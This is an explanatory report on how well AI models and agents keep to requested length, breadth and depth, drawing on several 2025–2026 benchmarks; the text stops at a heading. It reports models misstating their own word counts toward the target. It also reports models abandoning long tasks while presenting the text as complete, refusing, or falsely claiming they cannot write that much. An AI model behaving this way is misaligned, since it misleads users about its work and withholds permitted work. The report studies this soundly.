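# Do AI agents follow instructions on the length, breadth and depth of what they write?

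## What does it mean to follow an instruction on length, breadth or depth?

People who commission a report usually say how long it may be, which matters it must cover and how far it must go into them. These are instructions on length, breadth and depth, and people now give them to AI systems as well as to colleagues and consultants. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) combines all three in one request. Twenty AI models received a packet of documents about an invented military crisis and were asked for the analysis that a planning staff does first. The analysis had to cover twelve numbered matters under headings in no more than 3,000 words. The models also had to "cover every required section before adding depth to any one". A reader can check length and breadth with a word counter and the list of matters, but depth is harder to check because the request does not define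 it.

The systems that receive such requests are built on language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, add that piece and repeat the step. The pieces are tokens, often parts of words, so a model produces text in a different unit from the one people use to state lengths. The amount of text a model can take into account at once is limited and is called its context window. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of that window from a few dozen tokens in early models to as many as ten million. A current model therefore has ample room for a 3,000-word report.

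An agent is a language model that takes several steps, using tools such as a search engine, before it delivers a result. A research agent, which companies often sell as "deep research", searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. The models in *MA-Bench* were not agents in this sense, because they received all the documents at once and did not search. Their task still isolates a research agent's last step, turning source material into a text of the right size and content.

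### Length

A length instruction can set an exact length, a maximum, a minimum or a range. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models write to a requested length, uses the first three, labelled "equal to", "at most" and "at least". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can verify, includes "write 450 to 500 words" among its examples. A range combines a minimum and a maximum. An exact length with a tolerance is also a range, so 1,000 words give or take 10% means 900 to 1,100 words.

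A maximum is easier to meet than an exact target because a text can miss it only by being too long. A model that writes 600 words whatever the request will always satisfy "at most 1,000 words", but it needs some control over length to land between 900 and 1,100. Meeting a maximum is therefore weak evidence that a model can write to a specified length. Meeting a low minimum is also weak evidence if the model is long-winded, though a high minimum is a real test. Zhang and colleagues give full marks to every text within a maximum or above a minimum, and all 26 models they tested scored lowest on exact targets.

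The usual measure of a miss is the length deviation:

$$\text{length deviation} = \frac{\text{actual length} - \text{requested length}}{\text{requested length}}$$

If a user asks for 1,000 words, a 700-word text deviates by −30% and a 1,300-word text by +30%. Anyone scoring these misses has to choose whether to treat them as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues think a text that is too long does less harm, because the user can cut it, whereas a user given a short text has to write the rest. Their score out of 100 therefore falls faster for texts that are too short. A text half the requested length scores about 8, and one that is one and a half times the requested length scores about 37.

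Even counting needs a rule. The program that Zhang and colleagues use counts unbroken runs of letters, digits and apostrophes, so "well-known" comes out as two words where most word processors give one. In a report with a long reference list, the decision to count the list or leave it out can settle whether the report complies. Once the rule stands, though, nobody has to exercise judgment, and two people with the same program will get the same answer. That makes length the cleanest of the three requirements to study. (The wording of the request can still matter: *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gives a case in which a model meets an exact word count under one phrasing and misses the same count under another.)

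### Breadth

Breadth is how many of the relevant directions or requested items a report covers. Evaluators measure it with a checklist of rubric items, each a checkable statement of what the report must or must not contain. A word counter can't do this, because a report can discuss risk at length without using the word "risk". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require each item to make a single claim, allow only a yes or no answer, and concern something visible in the text. An instruction to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" therefore becomes two items, since a brief might address one and omit the other.

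Checking hundreds of reports against a long checklist is too much work for people, so most studies use a judge model, a language model that grades reports against rubric items. In *MA-Bench*, the judge model receives the brief and the rubric items with their correct answers, but not the source documents, and lists the items the brief fails. These verdicts are less reliable than a word count. When a majority of the four human planners agreed on a verdict, the judge matched it 78% of the time, and the planners often disagreed among themselves.

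An instruction like "Cover these twelve points" is checkable because it lists the points, but the grader still has to decide how much text counts as covering one. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, the judge model must mark a requirement false if the report mentions it "only briefly/superficially", so the test of breadth also measures depth to some extent. *DEER* (2025) separates the two by labelling every rubric item as either coverage or quality. A report can then earn credit for including a requested item and lose credit for treating it badly.

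### Depth

An instruction to "go into depth" gives no list of things to cover and no unit to measure them in. Suppose a request asks for a deep account of a company's decline, and the report gives three causes with a paragraph on each. One reader may want more causes, another the evidence behind each cause, and a third the events that led up to it. All three could call the report shallow, and a report that satisfied one of them could still disappoint the others. There is no fact about whether the report followed the instruction until someone specifies which of these depth means.

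Instructions about how the agent works, rather than what it produces, do not help either. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator who sees only the finished report cannot tell whether the agent obeyed an instruction such as "read each file individually".

Studies define depth in different ways and so measure different things. *DR³-Eval* relies on a judge model's overall assessment of the analysis. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the question, and counts a request as deep if answering it takes four or more reasoning steps, each dependent on the last. *MA-Bench* does not score depth under that name, but it sorts its items by whether one document states the answer, several documents together yield it, or the planner must infer it. A reader who complains that a report merely repeats its sources probably wants more inference.

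Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, offer the most exact definition. They build a tree of linked facts from Wikipedia around a topic and ask how far a report follows the links. One of their topics is the roguelike, a genre of dungeon-exploration games. A chain in its tree runs from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, from *Rogue* to permadeath (a character who dies stays dead), and from permadeath to "save scumming", the trick of restoring a saved file to undo a death. Each link is one rubric item, and the judge model decides whether the report covers it. The score then builds up from the far end of the chain. At the last link it is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if not. At every earlier link it is

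$$D = 0.25x + 0.75d\,(0.75 + 0.25x)$$

where $x$ is 1 or 0 for the link itself and $d$ is the depth score of what lies beyond it. If that chain stood alone, a report that mentioned only *Rogue* would score 0.25. Adding permadeath would bring it to 0.44, and adding save scumming to 1. A report that covered *Rogue* and save scumming but left out permadeath, the link between them, would score 0.67. In the full tree the chains branch, and the best-developed branches count most. Breadth, by contrast, gives equal weight to each of ten research directions.

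This measure is a proxy for depth, and its weights are a matter of choice. Huang and colleagues varied the weights and found that the ranking of agents barely moved, so the ranking doesn't depend much on them, but this doesn't test whether the measure captures depth. The scores also agreed fairly well with experts' own ratings of depth. Depth in the ordinary sense includes reasons and consequences as well as connected facts, and a chain of Wikipedia links captures the facts best. A historian who spent four pages on why permadeath appealed to players might follow few links and still write a deeper account than someone who followed many.

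### What the request states and what the grader expects

Requirements differ in where they come from as well as in how they are checked. Some are stated in the request, such as the word limit or the twelve headings. Others appear only in the grader's rubric, as content that a good report should contain even though nobody asked for it. An omission, meaning required content that is missing rather than wrong, can violate either kind of requirement. The two kinds of omission are easy to confuse because both lower the same score.

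Sharma and colleagues distinguish explicit requirements from implicit ones. If the request is to compare two products and recommend one, a report without a recommendation fails an explicit requirement. If the request is to explain a medical treatment, a well-informed reader would also expect the side effects, so a report that omits them fails an implicit requirement. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, experts label every rubric item as explicit or implicit, and separately as objective or subjective. An implicit item can still be objective. "Mentions the side effects", for example, may be objective to check even when the request doesn't ask for them.

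The hidden items can require much more than the request mentions, as the roguelike case shows. The request covers the origins of the genre: the earlier games behind it, the limits of the hardware, the influence of tabletop role-playing, the people involved, and why the genre's features lasted. One hidden item requires the report to say that *Hack*, a successor to *Rogue*, was ported to other platforms, some of them with graphical tiles in place of text characters. The example report that Huang and colleagues print, written by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, leaves this out without breaking any instruction. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept such details out of the requests to avoid giving away the answers. They have about 306 hidden items for each request, so a 2,300-word report that tried to satisfy them all would have seven or eight words for each.

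Most tests of breadth and depth are wholly or largely of this second kind. Coverage here is the weighted share of required content that appears in a report, and each study's researchers choose the requirements and the weights. The best agent in *DRBench Pro* reaches 57% overall coverage, but that does not mean it ignored 43% of what the user asked for.

*MA-Bench* includes both stated instructions and unstated expectations. The twelve headings are in the request, while the 74 to 170 rubric items for each scenario are not. But the request partly covers some of those items. One brief referred to "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. The models were not asked to list partner governments, but they were told to be specific and to name commands, units and authorities exactly as the sources do. One could fairly say that the brief broke a stated instruction, or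 that it missed an unstated expectation about how specific to be.

It can still be fair to judge a report by unstated expectations. Much of what people pay an expert for is knowing what belongs in a report without being told, and a physician who forgets side effects has done poor work even if the question didn't mention them. But omitting a stated item is evidence of not following the instruction, while omitting an unstated one is evidence of poor knowledge or judgment, or perhaps of a grader with unusual expectations. The same problem arises for agents that operate a computer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates how far a mismatch between the instruction and the grading criteria makes such agents look unreliable.

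### Averages and compliance rates

Suppose a client asks an agent ten times for a 1,000-word report. Five of the reports are 700 words long and five are 1,300. The average length is 1,000 words and the average signed deviation is zero, but no report is within 10% of the target. With that tolerance, the compliance rate, which is the share of outputs that meet the requirement, is 0%. If the client had asked for at most 1,000 words, the same reports would have had a compliance rate of 50%.

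Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an empty page and a 128-word text average exactly 64 words, the target length. Averaging the absolute deviations instead fixes this problem, and the ten reports then miss their target by 30% on average. But the client still can't tell from that figure how many of the reports are usable.

Averages can mislead about breadth in the same way. If an agent writes ten reports and each covers eleven of the twelve points requested, its average coverage is about 92%, but none of the reports complies with the request. Another agent might cover all twelve points in nine reports and only two in the tenth. Its average is also about 92%, but its compliance rate is 90%. Someone who must send every report to a client would much prefer the second agent, provided they could spot the one bad report.

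An agent may also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeat runs in which gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others, so the average hardly moved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, meaning whether an agent always succeeds or always fails at the same task, as a separate quantity. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports both the average accuracy over all runs and the share of cases that a system gets right on every run. The second figure can be far lower. For example, if an agent keeps to a word limit 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

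Whether a text meets a length limit also depends on which version is counted. In *MA-Bench*, thirty briefs by the model Kimi K3 averaged 2,819 words, under the limit of 3,000, but ten went over. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues truncated those ten at the limit before grading, so every brief the judge model received was short enough. First-pass compliance, the share of first outputs that met the limit before any correction or retry, was two in three.

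## How closely do language models hit a stated word count, and why do they miss?

*LIFEBENCH* is the broadest test of how well models write to a requested length, although newer models have replaced all 26 it covers. Zhang and colleagues used 360 writing tasks: 120 questions to answer, 120 creative pieces, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Half the tasks are in English and half in Chinese, where the program counts characters instead of words. They gave each model every task at ten target lengths, which double from 16 words to 8,192, with each of the three kinds of instruction (exact length, maximum and minimum), for a total of 10,800 requests per model.

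For an exact target, the score out of 100 depends only on the length deviation, $LD$:

$$\text{Length Score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the request is for 1,000 words. An 800-word text has a deviation of −0.2 and scores $100e^{-1}$, or 36.8. A 1,200-word text has a deviation of +0.2 and scores $100e^{-0.4}$, or 67.0. A text that is 10% short and a text that is 25% long both score 61.

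A model that always wrote 900 words when asked for 1,000 would have an average score of 61. On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged less than 60. The exceptions were OpenAI's o3-mini at 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on at 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. On average, o3-mini's responses were too long or too short by 13% of the target. Most of the other models missed by between 20% and 40%.

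Scores fall steeply as the target length grows, which the averages don't show. o3-mini scored above 80 at every target up to 128 words and above 70 from 256 to 2,048 words. Over that second range, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. At targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, the score of a text about 18% too short.

Of the 26 models, 19 had average scores above 90 when given only a maximum length, but only six did when given a minimum. Nineteen models scored lowest on summaries. Nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most of them tended to write too much in Chinese.

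Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could produce the maximum output their vendors advertise. They asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as its limit allowed if that was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length even in their longest 10% of outputs. Only two Qwen models did so in their longest 25%. Most of the models that fell short stopped well before their token limits, so the limits can't explain where they stopped.

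### Models of 2026

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* tested whether models could answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82% of the time, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off 63%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58%. Across eleven models, the average error was only 0.7 words. A typical failure was "The capital of France is Paris", which has six words instead of the five requested. When the request allowed anything from 8 to 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied every time.

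An exact count is a harsh standard for such short answers, because one extra word in a ten-word answer is already a 10% deviation. But in the same study, compliance also depended on how the instruction was worded. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 81% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but only 36% of the time when the number came at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). In another set, its rate fell from 81% to 24% when the instruction read "Use no word count except N". The counting is equally difficult in all these requests, so some misses must come from how the model responds to the instruction rather than from an inability to count. The targets stop at 12 words, so we don't know whether wording matters as much for a 1,000-word report.

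Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *POLARIS*. They trained a small model to write stories and compared it with leading models on 180 story prompts, 30 in each of six ranges of requested length. The table gives the average length deviation for three leading models and for Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights.

| Requested words | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B |
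|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | +52% | +6% | +26% | +2% |
| 2,000–3,000 | +36% | +10% | +19% | +2% |
| 3,000–4,000 | +29% | +18% | +12% | +4% |
| 4,000–6,000 | +26% | +20% | −7% | +1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | +20% | +26% | −15% | −6% |
| 8,000–12,000 | −6% | +9% | −43% | −18% |

GPT-5.4 wrote too much in every range but the longest. At 1,000 to 2,000 words, the lengths people most often want, its stories were about 50% longer than requested. A single text that far over would get a Length Score of 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote well over the target in some ranges and far under it in others. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its average over all 180 stories was only 1% below the target.

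GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote full-length stories when asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, so the collapse at long targets that Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 no longer affects every leading model. But both models overshot targets between 4,000 and 8,000 words by 20% or more.

The smaller Qwen model kept closest to the requested length up to 8,000 words, so general capability does not determine how closely a model hits a word count. But the quality of its stories fell as the requested length grew, from a score of 55 in the shortest range to 25 in the longest. Human-written stories averaged 69 on the same scale. Gemma 4 26B, another open model, lost little quality in the longest range, but its stories there were only about a quarter of the requested length. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that a short text is easier to keep coherent. Measuring only length or only quality would therefore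 make one of these two models look better than it is.

There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to reports. All the texts are fiction, and creative writing was the best category for 14 of the 26 models in *LIFEBENCH*. Fiction is easier to lengthen because a writer can always invent another scene, while a report has a limited stock of facts. The leading models also had a cap of 16,384 output tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words, which may have cut some of the longest stories short, especially if hidden reasoning counted towards it. The figures are also averages, so they don't give the compliance rate.

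### Variation from one run to the next

A client who sends the same request twice may get texts of quite different lengths. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, call this length volatility. They sent each request to a model five times and divided the standard deviation of the five lengths by their mean. The earlier example of five 700-word reports and five 1,300-word ones has a volatility of 30%. They also measured how close the mean length came to the target:

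$$\text{mean length accuracy} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\text{mean length} - \text{target}|}{\text{target}}\right)$$

On this measure the same ten reports score a perfect 100.

Volatility on its own can be just as misleading. One task called for 100 sections and about 20,000 words in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest volatility of any model, 1.9%, because it stopped after two sections every time and averaged 176 words. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a volatility of 34%. LongWriter-8B, a small model trained specifically to write long texts, averaged 6,320 words with a volatility of 45%. No model finished the task as instructed when asked for more than 50 sections.

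These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The figures show that volatility can be large, but not how large it is in current models. The published averages for the stories in *POLARIS* don't show this either, because they don't separate variation between prompts from variation between runs of one prompt.

### Tokens, words and the missing count

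A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the text. Nothing in this procedure fixes the length in advance. How likely the model is to pick the end token depends heavily on whether the text reads as finished. To finish at 1,000 words, the model would have to keep a running estimate of how many words it has written, compare it with the target, and stretch or compress the remaining material to fit.

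The mismatch between tokens and words makes the estimate harder. A thousand English words usually come to about 1,300 tokens, but a text full of rare names or technical terms needs more, so even an exact token count would give only an approximate word count.

Zhang and colleagues told models to end each text with its word count, then compared that number with the real one. In the examples they present, models exceeded short targets and understated the count, and fell short of long targets and overstated it. Both errors make the text look closer to the target than it is. GLM-4-9B-Chat was the extreme case, reporting the requested number however much it had written. The reported count is itself generated text, and the most predictable number to generate is the one in the request. Counting the words with a program is therefore a reliable way to check whether a text complies, and the model's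 own count is not.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' ability to estimate length separately from their ability to write to a target. Three small open models wrote 1,000 summaries of government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. Each model was then given its own summaries and asked to estimate their length. The errors were larger for longer summaries, but a model that was always wrong by 20% would show the same pattern. A more telling result is that Llama-3.1-8B estimated words much better than tokens and also controlled them better. When summarising, it missed the target by an average of 33 words when the target was in words, and by 109 tokens when the target was in tokens.

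The models followed length targets poorly in either unit. With targets of 100 to 400 words, the three models landed within 10 words of the target in only 6% to 14% of their summaries. They kept to the target length much better when Xiao and colleagues inserted the true running count at the end of sentences, which is good evidence that the lack of a count was a cause of the misses.

Language models do carry some information about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict how many tokens a small open model had left to write. The probe's inputs were the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each token on the way to choosing the next one. In three models with seven to eight billion parameters, the probe beat the best constant guess on every dataset, but its average error on ordinary-language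 tasks ranged from 37 to 196 tokens, depending on the model and the dataset.

The probe seems to pick up something that influences the text. In one of the models, Merzouk and colleagues could lengthen or shorten answers to maths problems by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found. In another model, the predicted remainder jumped by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often comes just before it reworks a solution. (The probe may simply react to that word, as they acknowledge.)

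The probe therefore recovers a rough forecast of the current answer's length, not a count of the words already written. The tasks were mostly maths problems and exam questions with no word count to meet. An error of a hundred tokens would make the forecast useless for a 50-word caption but would hardly matter for a 3,000-word report. However, there is no reason to expect the error to stay that small over a much longer text.

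These results count against the strongest version of the claim in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) that models control length poorly because they have no internal representation of it. The representation may exist but be too coarse, or too loosely connected to the writing, to be of much use. The paper's own experiment is consistent with this weaker claim, since small models that practised both counting the words in their own outputs and hitting length targets controlled length better than models that practised only hitting targets.

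### How far models can count

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced a test called Stable Counting Capacity, which measures counting without any writing. A model receives a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and must count them. In the original design, the model received 16 rows of random lengths within a range, and moved on to a longer range as long as its error stayed below 5%. Because the items are identical, the task leaves no room for knowledge or interpretation, and each row has one correct answer.

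Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, later enlarged the test to 205 models and changed the procedure. They try every length in ascending order and mark each answer as exactly right or wrong. They then fit two success rates to the results, one above a half for lengths up to a cut-off $\tau$ and one below a half for longer lengths, and take the best-fitting $\tau$ as the model's counting capacity. A single mistake at a short length therefore doesn't end the test.

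The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy stays near 100% and then drops abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. Past that point, many answers are round numbers and others are off by exactly 100. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest groups of models, while the typical context window grew about 80-fold. A model can therefore take in a very long text and still be unable to count exactly what is in it.

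Every one of these capacities is below 1,000, but that doesn't show that models can't count the words in a 1,000-word report as they write it. The test covers items in the prompt, not words the model is writing, and it requires an exact answer, while most clients would accept a length within 5% of the target. Results also depend heavily on the symbols used. One leading model counted 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs.

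Prose also differs from a row of identical letters in that its words vary and its sentences and paragraphs provide landmarks. Variety alone doesn't seem to help. When Dai and Fan mixed the item to be counted with other items, six open models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform rows. A probe could still read a weakened signal of the count in the models' early layers even where the answers were wrong, but the later layers failed to turn that signal into a correct number. Merzouk and colleagues found something similar for length, where the model also contains some information that its output doesn't use accurately.

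Landmarks do help if the model can attach a written number to them. Three models followed long chains of pointers and updates at loads up to several times their counting capacities. In these tasks, they could write down the current value at each step and find it again. The low capacities are therefore best read as a limit on counting without writing the count down. A model that numbers its words as it drafts is doing a different, easier task.

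### Counting while reasoning

Reasoning models produce working text before the final answer, and they can use it to draft and count words. Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working text at targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft, counted the words, and revised or started again if the number was wrong. This partly worked at short lengths and failed at long ones.

The amount of writing the method requires explains much of that. Counting a 16-word sentence by writing a number beside each word takes a line or two. Doing the same for 8,192 words means drafting the entire text in the working, numbering every word, and then writing it all again as the answer, with another round of drafting and numbering for each revision. A model that skips this and estimates the length of its draft relies on the silent count again. This is a case study of one model, so other models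 may use their working differently.

The scores in *LIFEBENCH* suggest that reasoning brings a modest benefit overall. Five models appeared in versions with and without it, and the reasoning version scored higher on exact targets in four cases:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 |
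| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 |

No gain exceeded six points. OpenAI's two reasoning models also scored far apart, at 48.3 for o1-mini and 75.4 for o3-mini, so room to draft does not guarantee a high score. How a model uses that room and how its developers trained it must matter more.

Reasoning doesn't help the typical model count rows of identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. A note such as "forty so far" doesn't help, because nothing in the row marks which item was the fortieth. Prose doesn't have that problem, so drafting a sentence and then counting its words can work. An agent with a word-counting program doesn't have to count silently, however long the text is.

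### Stopping early and refusing

Models often abandon the task when the target is long. A counting error can't explain, for example, why a model would write 176 words when the task calls for 20,000. Some models stop partway and present the text as complete, while others refuse or falsely claim that they can't write that much. Zhang and colleagues found that such behaviour rose sharply above 4,096 words and on average affected more than 10% of outputs at 8,192 words. A model described by He and colleagues stopped after 10 of 40 sections and closed with a polite remark in the style of a chat assistant. They also found models that wrote the opening sections in order and then jumped to the last one. A reader who skims such a text may not notice that the middle is missing, because it has a beginning and an end.

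One likely cause is that models learn to be assistants from example answers, and few of those are very long. To make the LongWriter models, developers added long examples to the training of two existing models. At 8,192 words, the new models' Length Scores were 22 and 32 points higher than the originals', which supports this explanation. Averaged over all lengths, however, one gained only two points on exact targets and the other lost six, so the long examples taught the models to keep writing without teaching them when to stop.

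Training on example answers can't fully explain refusals, because Zhang and colleagues also observed them in a base model, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that models stop because the context window overflows and the instruction drops out of it. But that can't explain the results on their own 100-section task, where most models stopped before 2,000 words, a small fraction of what the models' context windows hold.

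The difference between miscounting and stopping early matters when checking a text. A report that is 15% too long probably contains everything it should and needs trimming. A report that is 80% too short is usually missing whole sections, and if asked to expand it, the model may pad the existing ones.

### Long inputs

Agents seldom write from a short prompt. A research agent may have collected many pages of source material before it starts its report, and long inputs make length control worse. Zhang and colleagues took documents from their summarising tasks and cut each one to three sizes (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000). They gave the models the same task at each size, which was to continue the text to a stated length. Length Scores fell markedly as the input grew for 21 of the 26 models, by up to 13.6 points. This probably accounts for part of the poor results on summaries,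 where the source documents were 10,000 to 15,000 words long.

It is less clear why the input should matter. The length instruction is a few tokens among thousands, and its influence on each new token may weaken as other text accumulates. A study by He and colleagues looked at this influence directly, but in long outputs rather than long inputs. It traced attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, in two small Qwen models asked to write a 40-section diary. While the writing went well, attention to the instruction rose briefly at the start of every section. In the smaller model, these peaks disappeared after about 1,500 tokens and the text began to repeat itself. In the larger one, an unusually high peak came just before the model skipped from an early section to the last.

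He and colleagues present this as a correlation, and their evidence from two small models can't support a stronger claim. The fading attention might cause the failure, or something else might cause both, such as a text that has already departed from its plan. If attention is part of the cause, a long set of sources and a long report would each weaken the instruction's effect, and a research agent has to deal with both at once.

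## Do agents keep to a length limit in expert reports, and what does the limit cost?

In *MA-Bench*, models write long briefs from long sets of documents. Each of the ten scenarios has ten to twelve documents that total between 36,000 and 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. The documents include intelligence summaries, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. Planning experts wrote them about invented crises in real places, and deliberately left some reports unconfirmed and some figures in conflict. The experts also wrote 1,257 rubric items for grading the briefs.

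Each of the twenty models received a scenario in a single prompt and wrote the whole brief in one response, at least three times per scenario. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed the test to work for multi-step agents too, but ran it only on single models, so no model could measure a draft with a word-counting program and shorten it before submitting it.

The last paragraph of the prompt sets a very clear limit: "the brief must not exceed 3,000 words", and anything past that point "is discarded before grading". The limit is a maximum, a kind of length instruction that most models in *LIFEBENCH* followed easily.

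### Overruns in *MA-Bench*

Of the 660 briefs, 289 (44%) were longer than 3,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 | 30 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4,569 | 2,781–7,610 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 2,687–3,967 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101–3,798 | 39 of 50 |
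| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 2,255–8,141 | 23 of 30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3,356 | 1,997–4,464 | 23 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 2,703–4,429 | 23 of 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3,155 | 2,617–3,778 | 21 of 30 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 3,563 | 1,716–6,995 | 18 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503–3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247–3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,435 | 1,444–3,898 | 4 of 30 |
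| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,416 | 2,038–2,939 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,111–2,826 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146–2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,111 | 1,794–2,296 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638–2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,663 | 1,458–2,089 | 0 of 30 |

The 44% average describes almost none of these models. Seven never broke the limit, eleven broke it more than half the time, and only Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell in between. The choice of model therefore matters far more than the average to someone with a firm word limit.

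A model's general ability doesn't predict whether it will keep to the limit. Claude Opus 5 usually overran, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 never did. DeepSeek's larger model overran much more often than its smaller one, but of Google's two Gemini models, only the lighter Flash always overran. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna have content scores within 0.01 of each other, yet Sol always kept to the limit and Luna broke it in 17 of 30 briefs.

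The overruns also follow different patterns. Most briefs from Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna were within a few hundred words of 3,000, over or under, as one would expect from a model that writes to the limit but tracks its word count only roughly. A different rule for counting words might move some of those briefs across the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash's briefs would be over under any counting rule, since the shortest was 44% too long. Claude Opus 5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote some briefs near the limit and others more than twice as long.

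Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut every overlong brief at 3,000 words, as they had threatened in the prompt. An average brief by Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 43% of its text. If its twelve sections were equally long and in the order of the prompt, the cut would fall in the seventh, on risk, and remove the five required sections after it, including the restated mission and the decision points.

### Keeping to the limit by instruction or by habit

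A model can also meet a maximum because it never writes that much, and the runs without a limit help to tell the two cases apart. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave all twenty models the same prompt again with the length paragraph removed. GPT-6 Astra then averaged 7,084 words and GPT-5.4 averaged 5,898, so the limit had made both models cut their briefs by about two thirds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B averaged under 1,800 words without any limit. Their perfect records therefore show very little about whether they follow length instructions. (Gemini 3.1 Pro in fact wrote more with the limit than without it, perhaps because it treated 3,000 words as a hint about the expected size.)

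The models that did respond to the limit stayed well below it. GPT-6 Astra's longest brief was about 500 words under the limit, and its average brief was 667 words under. Leaving a margin is sensible for a writer who can't count reliably, but the unused words could have held content.

### More reasoning effort

Many model providers let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. Five of the models wrote briefs at low, medium and high effort, and all five wrote more as the effort rose:

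| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,922 | 5,239 | 5,453 | 90 of 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,344 | 2,392 | 2,399 | 0 of 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,260 | 2,333 | 2,375 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,584 | 2,034 | 2,321 | 0 of 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,065 | 2,111 | 2,246 | 0 of 90 |

At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 9,742 reasoning tokens per brief, roughly enough to draft a 3,000-word brief twice, but the final text got longer. The result covers only this model because the other four had no length problem to fix. Nobody has run the same comparison on Claude Opus 5 or Nemotron 3 Ultra, which might respond differently.

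### Research agents with a 1,200-word target

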